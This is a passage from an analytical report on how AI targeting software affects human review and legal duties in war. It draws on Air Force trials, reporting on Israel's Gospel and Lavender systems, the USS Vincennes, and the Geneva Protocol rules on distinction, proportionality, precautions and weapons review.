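Brief training could therefore move an officer from mild suspicion to overconfidence. The evidence on real experts is thinner. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### Trials with serving officers

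The US Air Force has run a series of trials in Las Vegas that come closer to real work. In each, software companies spend about two weeks with military operators and build tools for a particular decision. In the July 2025 trial, the decision was which aircraft and weapon to use against an already identified target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took about 16 minutes to produce three.

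Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software had proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He concluded that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It added that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

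The same account mentions two companies whose tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of them were valid, 90 of the 300 would be bad, and no operator could find those by reading the list. In practice she would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so avoiding the bad ones would depend on the software ranking them low.

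Results improved in the next trial, in which American, British and Canadian operators planned more complex operations. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were workable. The comparison slightly favours the software because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Even so, the gap is large enough that a commander would be foolish to ignore the software.

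It also changes the person's role. Operators whose own plans fail half the time may still be good at spotting flaws in someone else's, but the published results give no figure for this. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force, reports that the operators' trust in the AI rose steadily. One lieutenant who had arrived sceptical came to regard some of the plans as "about 80% solutions". Her trust rose because the tools were useful, and she still expected to correct them. Rising trust is good only if operators keep catching the plans that do not work. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes a later trial in which researchers collected data on each run and on how operators coped with the workload, but it gives no error or detection rates either.

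The Air Force could cheaply measure how well operators check the software's proposals. Its trials already use simulated battles, so the organisers could insert known mistakes into the software's output and count how many the operators found.

Distrust also occurs in trials. The War Zone describes an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

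### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of officers reviewing large numbers of proposals from AI systems. The two systems that have drawn most attention are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which mainly proposes places to attack, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings, and Lavender, which proposes people. Fortune (2024) describes Lavender as giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. At one point its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people.

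The most detailed later account is a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, which left reviewers with far more targets to check.

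The claims about very short reviews come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham in April 2024. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes Abraham's report that officers spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* repeats the figure. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that one officer admitted having "zero added-value as a human" beyond rubber-stamping the targets.

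The army had apparently decided that Lavender needed little checking. According to the officers, Ynet reports, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found them 90 per cent accurate, and the army then approved wide use of the system. If that rate held for a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking that a target was male could have spared only women among those 3,700.

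The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. They told the Guardian that they did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. They said that what journalists called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. They added that, besides the independent check by analysts, their directives required commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

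Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scored how likely a person was to belong to a militant group, which seems to contradict the IDF's denial. But they and others described more checking than Abraham's sources did. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre at the start of the war, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours.

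Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing the Post's investigation, but the investigation supports this only for some units and periods. According to the NZ Herald, the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender and cut this to one when the war began. A person quoted in the investigation accepted that halving the checks was reasonable in wartime, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work." A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Someone else recalled that at times the only requirement was that the target be male, which matches Abraham's account.

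The accounts conflict less if each applies to different people. The IDF described what their rules required. Analysts in the target centre may often have followed those rules, while officers elsewhere may have spent 20 seconds checking a name. Nobody outside the military can say how common each practice was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF open their systems to inspection.

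Participants in an experiment all get the same few seconds to check a recommendation, but in Gaza commanders decided how much checking to require. By most accounts they reduced it because they wanted more targets. "We were constantly being pressured: 'bring us more targets,'" one officer said in the Arab News report. An officer who follows an order to check only a target's sex is not showing automation bias in the psychological sense, and training him to be more sceptical would do little good. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm too much would be a failure of senior officers. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) argues that both systems could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each recommendation.

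Every participant in the West Point experiment knew whether the advice came from a machine, but senior Israeli commanders did not. Individual analysts could look up the data behind a prediction, but the reports that reached commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander who does not know when he is relying on software cannot trust it too much or too little.

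Even a diligent check is of little use if the reviewer relies on the same bad data as the software. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The soldier who spoke to the Post described one such approximation. To estimate what share of civilians remained in an area of northern Gaza, his unit used the phones connecting to a nearby mast to judge how many people were there, then divided that number by the usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building turned green on the screen, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 250 phones connect to the mast. The building shows green. But if there is also one person without a working phone for each phone connected, such as a child who doesn't own one or an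 adult with a flat battery, 500 people are still there, and the commander cannot tell this from the screen.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry contradicts part of this account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis did supply accurate data on the airliner's height and movement, but the crew got both wrong.

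The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Early in the flight, an operator querying the aircraft's transponder received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's main radar never picked up that code. The operator had to adjust his equipment by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and it may still have been receiving signals from the area around the airfield, where a military plane could have sent the code. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

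A sailor whose job was to keep the commanders informed then began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown it climbing steadily. Three other crew members backed him up, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which would also have shown the climb. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

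The radars of two nearby American frigates correctly showed the airliner flying level or climbing, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

The crew's first mistake was close to automation bias, because they took one ambiguous signal from a machine as a firm identification. They later ignored correct data because they were already sure that an F-14 was attacking, not because they had lost faith in Aegis, so algorithm aversion does not describe that mistake well. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject or misperceive information that does not fit what they expect. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 failed differently, because the machine's own classification was false.

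The experiments could not have produced the Vincennes's error, because each participant read the adviser's message directly and alone. On the ship, the data passed through a sailor and an officer before reaching Captain Will Rogers, who did not normally read the console himself and was occupied with the gunboats. Each man trusted the one before him. Adding reviewers does not help much if they all rely on one another's confidence instead of checking the screen.

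Rogers also faced consequences that a survey can't reproduce. In 1987 an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark had killed 37 American sailors, and new rules of engagement then made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm it was a fighter. By the time it was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide.

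Senior officers disagreed about whether reading the screen correctly would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who then led Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. He wrote that even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away, the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship. If someone had corrected the altitude, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield, flying straight at him and not answering his warnings.

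## What the laws of war ask of the person who decides

Captain Rogers was wrong about the aircraft, but a mistake does not by itself break the laws of war. Whether an officer acted lawfully depends on what the officer did to avoid a mistake with the time and information available. An honest error made after proper checks can be lawful. If nobody checked what a building was before striking it, the strike can be unlawful even if the building turns out to be an enemy depot.

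Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither, so the treaty itself bound none of them in the 2026 war. All three still had to obey customary law, which consists of rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

### Three duties in attack

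Under Article 48, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A naval barracks normally meets both conditions, but if the navy moves out and a school moves in, the building no longer does, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

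Under the rule of proportionality, even a strike on a lawful target can be unlawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 adds precautions, including a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Forces must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit and, if two targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians less.

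All three duties bind the United States as customary law, although some details remain in dispute. The United States counts certain objects that only sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds it, as military objectives, and many other states do not. Article 52 also requires forces to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or house is civilian. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual said that customary law did not include this presumption. A July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

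### Why proportionality is a judgment

Suppose software estimates that the smallest suitable bomb would kill four people in the houses beside a rocket launcher. On Monday the launcher is loaded and aimed at a base where 300 soldiers are asleep. On Thursday it has run out of rockets, and a ceasefire begins at midnight. The estimate is the same on both days, but many officers who would attack on Monday would consider four deaths excessive on Thursday.

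The treaty sets no rate for how many soldiers' lives justify one civilian death. Anyone who chose a rate so that a program could calculate the answer would be making the judgment in advance, for places they had never seen. The rate would also have to cover other kinds of harm. If a different bomb would kill nobody but wreck the pump that supplies 5,000 people with water, an officer has to decide which outcome is worse, and a better estimate of the blast would not settle that.

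The person who decides must also try to reduce the harm to civilians before she weighs it against the military advantage. If an enemy rocket launcher near houses cannot fire until a truck brings more rockets at noon, and the families leave for the market at nine, she should wait until nine to attack. Software can help a great deal by predicting when the houses will be empty, but someone has to request that prediction.

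### The people who "plan or decide upon" an attack

Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) reports that most states now read the words more broadly. Britain's military manual includes anyone who has any discretion in how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

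On that reading, the officer who gives final approval shares the duty with others. The targeting officer who accepted the nomination had discretion, and so did the major who loosened the software's settings in the earlier example. An analyst who only describes a building may have none, but one who proposes attacking it is helping to plan the attack. The wording probably doesn't cover an engineer who trained the image-recognition model three years earlier, because she planned no particular attack, even if her choices affected more strikes than anyone else's.

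A government can therefore say truthfully that a person made the final decision when someone on the planning staff had already breached Article 57.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object in the weapon's path is the one that people checked. The duty applies to the specific target, so knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help an officer with an unidentified lorry on her screen. According to Danish and Norwegian military manuals, placing a target on an approved list does not complete the duty, because forces must keep reassessing the target until they attack. The officers who planned the Minab strike could not lawfully treat an old database entry as proof that the building was still military.

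The treaty requires only what is feasible, and it does not specify how sure an attacker must be. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, tells planners to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject that as unrealistic in war. National standards vary:

| State | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
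| Britain | No "substantial doubt" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Some scholars think the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, rather than being fixed.

Even Norway's standard would rule out some uses of AI. In the worked example, fewer than half of the software's nominations were launchers, so an officer who knew this and had only the label to go on could not lawfully approve any of them. A high confidence score might not help, because it may reflect only how closely a vehicle resembles the launchers in the training data.

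### What a commander must know about the software

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person in her position would have done. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what was known at the time, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace the idea to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. His troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him.

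This standard protects commanders who make honest mistakes, but it gives less protection to those who could easily have learned what they didn't know. A commander who relies on software without knowing when it fails is poorly informed. Under a US-led political declaration on military AI, commanders should "exercise appropriate care", and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as a conscious decision about a particular system in a particular setting. The commander should base that decision on what the system does, her training with it, her knowledge of the target and surroundings, and the law.

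The person who decides needs to know where the developers tested the system, how often it is wrong in conditions like those she faces, how old its data are, and whether a second source that agrees with it is independent of it. She does not need to understand the mathematics. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive information about a system's training, testing and risks.

They also argue that a commander must stop using a system as soon as she has reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if orders from above require its use. This may be hard to do in practice, because she sees mistakes only in her own sector and may not learn of most of those. The evidence that would justify her doubt is spread across other headquarters.

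Ignoring software's advice can also be a fault, depending on the advice. The ICRC commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published its own observations with the report. In them, it wrote that commanders must assess information from all available sources, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to be enough. An alert that intelligence is out of date is part of the available information, so an officer who dismisses it without a reason has probably not done everything feasible. This is why the alerts before the Minab strike matter legally. Sari notes that a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia reached a similar conclusion, that a commander must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

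The three duties never oblige anyone to attack, so an officer who rejects a correct recommendation to attack does not breach them, though she may have to answer to her superiors if the launcher she declined to attack then fires. A reasonable commander may also discount an alert that has been wrong forty times that week.

Better technology could raise the standard over time. Trabucco and Larsen expect more accurate software to make people demand more certainty from commanders, and worry that some commanders will become too cautious. A higher standard would also benefit civilians. In 2003 few headquarters could have compared every building on a long target list with a fresh satellite image. An army whose software can do this overnight will find it much harder to argue that the check was not feasible.

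### Ninety seconds to decide

The Cove describes an imagined decision that severely tests this standard. At 2.47 am, an Australian commander in a coalition operation receives a recommendation to strike. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The confidence score is 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

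The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, improvises a question for the ally's intelligence officer, and approves the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for six months afterwards.

The article accepts that the reasonable-commander test still applies, but Australian doctrine lacks an agreed way to meet that test in 90 seconds. The general policies of Australia's allies do not supply one either, since they do not specify what the commander should check. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

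The article suggests five questions for the legal officer:

1. Can we tell that the target is lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI?
2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the data come from, and what is doubtful about them?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the ally uses?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

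A commander with thirty seconds to decide has six seconds for each of the five questions. The first question is the most valuable, but nobody can answer it in six seconds unless someone has already gathered the independent evidence. The article ends with the reminder that "You can say no." A reasonable commander would let the time run out if nobody has gathered that evidence and the target is not about to kill anyone.

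### Does the law require a human decision?

Governments broadly agree that people must comply with the law and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. They disagree about whether existing law requires a person to judge each attack.

The United States holds that the duties fall on people and that the law does not dictate how they fulfil them. The Pentagon's manual says the law of war does not require weapons to make legal determinations. A commander can comply by deciding beforehand that using a certain weapon in a certain place will be lawful. The United States treats "appropriate levels of human judgment" as policy. Sari reports that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, several delegations have objected that a general requirement of human judgment and control does not clearly reflect an existing legal rule.

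The ICRC takes the opposing view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that the three duties presuppose human judgment about a specific context, so people cannot delegate the finding that an attack is lawful to a machine. Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike it might carry out, wherever and whenever it is active, will be lawful. That paper does not cover decision-support systems, but the ICRC took the same position on them in its comments on Holland Michel's report, saying that technical indicators can inform but not replace a person's judgment that a target is lawful.

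Scholars also disagree about whether the law requires human judgment. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that it obliges states to exercise discretion in each case, which they think a machine following instructions cannot do. The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen takes the other side in his 2020 article *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*. His *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, from the same year, examines Article 57 provision by provision.

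Sari's analysis creates a difficulty for both sides. If the duty to verify concerns a specific target, a person who sends out a weapon to find its own target cannot fully verify that target before launch, because nobody yet knows what the weapon will select, so the weapon must do part of the checking. Nobody can weigh the harm around an unknown target either. Sari sees three ways for the people responsible to comply. They can bring a person back in before the strike, which takes time. They can let the machine weigh the harm, though almost everyone agrees that today's systems cannot make that judgment. Or they can program the weapon to break off whenever civilians or their property might be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

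Part of the dispute is over what counts as "an attack". If launching the weapon is the attack, a person has decided on it, but if each strike is a separate attack, it is hard to say that anyone decided on the third one. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits either reading. The diplomats who drafted it in the 1970s clearly assumed that people would make the decisions. That assumption supports the ICRC's position, but less strongly than an explicit rule would, and the protocol contains no such rule.

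The disagreement is narrower for decision-support systems, because a person still approves the strike. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) traces the requirement of human involvement to existing law but questions whether a human in the loop ensures meaningful judgment. Dorsey and Bo argue that software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They focus on precautions, which people must take long before anyone asks for approval.

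Blanchard and Bruun ask how far a person may rely on AI output when making a legal assessment. The law clearly allows some reliance, just as it allows commanders to rely on analysts. But an officer who accepts a label that neither she nor her staff can question has assessed very little. She would struggle to satisfy the ICRC, and she might also fail the American test if she had no reason to believe the label was right. The final human approval that Cooper promised therefore satisfies the law only if people have also done the checking that Article 57 requires.

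### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose an officer approves an attack on a vehicle that the software has labelled a launcher. It is a bus, and 30 civilians die.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. If the officer honestly believed her target was a launcher, she lacked that intent, even if she was careless. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack would also fail, because prosecutors would have to prove she knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and she expected hardly any.

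Such cases arose before AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

The criminal liability of the officer who approved the Minab strike depends partly on what she saw. If she saw only a label identifying the building as naval, a prosecutor could probably not prove intent. If she also saw a recent image of a playground, a court might not believe that her mistake was honest. The International Criminal Court would have difficulty hearing the case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute.

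In Galić's trial, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness, though not negligence, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court, by contrast, has generally required that the accused either meant to cause the result or was virtually certain it would follow.

Software makes the difference between these standards more important. In the worked example, about a third of the attacks that the weaker reviewer approved were on the wrong vehicle. If she knows this, she can be almost certain that she will approve attacks on many wrong vehicles, some probably carrying civilians. But each time she approves an attack, she believes that vehicle is probably a launcher. A court that accepts recklessness might convict her. It is much less clear whether a court that requires near-certainty could consider all her decisions together.

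A commander can be guilty of a crime she did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, she is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if her failure to control them properly led to the crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is easier to prove that someone should have known about a crime than that she intended it. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot do so, and neither did the officer who approved the attack on the bus if she made an honest mistake. A commander who bought a bad system, ignored its test results and allowed 20 seconds for each review may therefore not be liable under Article 28.

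Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and report breaches. Armed forces can enforce these duties through internal discipline, and national military law can also punish negligence. The Cove bases its proposal for reviewing AI-assisted strikes on these two articles.

Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability by blaming a recommendation from the Gospel, because people authorise the targets at several levels. They are right that the commander still has a duty to verify the target, but breaching that duty is not always a crime. It can also be harder to convict anyone when several people have authorised the target. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", and add that nobody may be able to explain how the system produced its output.

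After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the committee reviewing NATO's campaign advised against a criminal investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target and that senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the building and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured.

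A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. This rule fits failures like the Minab strike, in which several offices each had some of the facts and perhaps no single person knew enough to be guilty of a crime. The American government had access to all the facts, and its failure to connect them is strong evidence that it did not do everything feasible.

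Bringing a claim against a state is difficult. An honest mistake made after all feasible checks does not breach the laws of war, so the victims would have to show what the military failed to do, and the military holds most of the evidence. National courts generally cannot hear claims about another state's military operations, and the International Court of Justice can act only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

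The developer is the hardest to hold liable. Under the Rome Statute, someone who aids a war crime is guilty only if she acts for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who trained the software badly two years earlier had no such purpose and knew nothing of the attack. Victims could sue the company, but American law gives military contractors considerable protection when they build what the government specified or when a claim arises from combat. Hiding tests that showed the software confused buses with launchers would weaken the company's defence and strengthen that of an officer who relied on its assurances.

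## How legal duties shape the design of the system

An engineer who trains targeting software may be almost impossible to sue, but her choices affect whether an officer can carry out the duties in Article 57. An officer can't allow for the age of an image if the screen doesn't show its date, or call off an attack if her message can't reach the aircraft. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on how well the technology performs than on the legal discipline, transparency and human judgment with which armed forces use it. Officers can exercise that judgment only if engineers design the system to allow it.

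### From duties to features

| Duty | What engineers have to build | How testers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Known error rates for the conditions of use; dated lists of protected sites | Run the software on unfamiliar places and weather, and count its mistakes |
| Proportionality | An estimate of civilian harm that shows its uncertainty | Compare past estimates with what investigators later found |
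| Precautions | Time to verify, and a way to cancel | Change a fact after approval and see whether the strike stops |
| Accountability | A record of what each person saw and did | Ask an outsider to reconstruct a decision from the record |

Whether a system can comply with the rule of distinction depends on how often its software mistakes civilian objects for military ones in the place and weather where an army will use it. Schraagen warns in *Bounded Autonomy* of the gap between demonstrations and the real world. Companies test self-driving cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and software that works in peacetime may fail in a war. The ICRC adds that a deceptive enemy can quickly make training data obsolete.

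Small tests can also be misleading. If software correctly labels 50 out of 50 snow-covered clinics, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it mislabels fewer than about 6 per cent of such clinics. To be equally confident that it mislabels fewer than one in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 clinics and find no mistakes, and few armies have that many images of snow-covered clinics.

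The share of recent nominations that turned out to be launchers would be more useful to an officer than even a well-tested error rate. As launchers became scarcer in the worked example, each nomination became much less likely to be right, though the software could have shown the same confidence score beside each vehicle. Calculating the share requires someone to go back and check what the nominated vehicles were.

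Measuring an AI system's error rate can create legal risk. Lavender was reportedly wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that Israel therefore accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack, and that this could expose individuals to criminal charges. Ignorance of the error rate would be a poor defence under the reasonable-commander test, even though an armed force might prefer not to know it.

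Lists of protected sites need a date on every entry and a rule for handling old entries. Officials can ignore alerts, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, so engineers could instead have the system lock a target when its entry is old. Nobody could then submit the target for approval until an analyst had compared it with a recent image. A commander would need the power to override the lock in an emergency, but the system could require her to do so one target at a time and under her own name.

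When an officer judges whether a strike is proportionate, an average can hide the range of possible civilian deaths. Suppose software predicts an average of three civilian deaths from a strike on either of two houses. In one, a family of three is certainly at home. The other is probably empty, but there is one chance in ten that 30 people are sheltering in the cellar. An officer who sees only "3" cannot tell that the risks differ. If she sees the range, she may keep a drone over the second house for another hour to find out who is there.

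Commanders can also come to rely on numbers in place of their own judgment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the habit of quantifying targeting decisions to the Vietnam War. It argues that relying too heavily on computer models may displace the judgment of context that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. The Israeli display turned a building green once few enough phones remained nearby, which came close to giving commanders a verdict on the strike. Designers can show the likely harm without any colour or word that implies the strike is acceptable.

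The duty to take precautions requires that an order to cancel a strike travel as fast as the order to fire. Approval for a planned strike often comes a day or more in advance, so software should keep comparing the target with new reports. If phones appear in a building that was empty, the software could suspend the approval and return the target to the officer. The ICRC also wants armed forces to preserve time to deliberate, and notes that deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

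Accountability depends on records. DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, imagines a commander who sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, aged 30 to 40. The drone kills a civilian. If many men nearby wore blue hats, the order was too broad and the commander is mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its designers and testers may be at fault. If the drone could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be to blame.

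Investigators can distinguish these cases only if someone has kept the evidence. A good record would include the screen as the officer saw it, the software's version and settings, how long she had the file open, and every alert and where it appeared. A record of the alerts would resolve the main open question about the officer who approved the Minab strike. A good record would also mark which findings came from an algorithm, which senior Israeli commanders could not tell from the reports they received.

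### Weapons review

Lawyers can demand such features before a system enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. When the protocol was being drafted, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons.

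The treaty does not specify who should conduct the review. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that some states have standing committees, while others could leave it to a single official. Even a battlefield commander could conduct a review with her legal adviser, though she would probably lack the technical help that AI requires. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but researchers know of fewer than 20 that conduct reviews. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough they are.

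Reviewers examine test results, computer models, technical specifications and the way developers trained the system. They need to understand the technology well, but not as well as an engineer, so they work with technical experts. A state that buys a system cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review. This rule matters to coalitions like the one in The Cove's scenario, in which an ally supplied the AI model.

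AI makes the evidence harder to interpret. If nobody can explain how a neural network distinguishes soldiers from civilians, Buchan writes, its good test results may be due more to luck than to a sound method. A system that learns in use may behave in ways that testers never saw. An enemy could also alter the appearance of a school bus so that software classifies it as a military vehicle. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system's use or reject it.

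Restrictions on a weapon's use can be specific. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions, and engineers could also prevent the vehicle from firing outside them.

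In practice, a review may come too late to influence the design. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground.

#### Whether targeting software needs a review

States disagree on whether decision-support software counts as a means of warfare. Under a common definition, which Buchan uses, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. By this test, software that only maps terrain doesn't need a legal review, but Lavender and the Gospel need one even though people make the final decisions.

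Trabucco and Larsen summarise four criteria proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska: whether the software could make it harder for a state to obey the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it gives commanders intelligence they can act on, and whether it contributes to harm on the battlefield. Maven would probably meet all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that the tests armed forces run before buying a system could address many of her concerns. Those tests could address reliability, but they usually measure whether a product meets its contract, which may not include any requirements about clinics.

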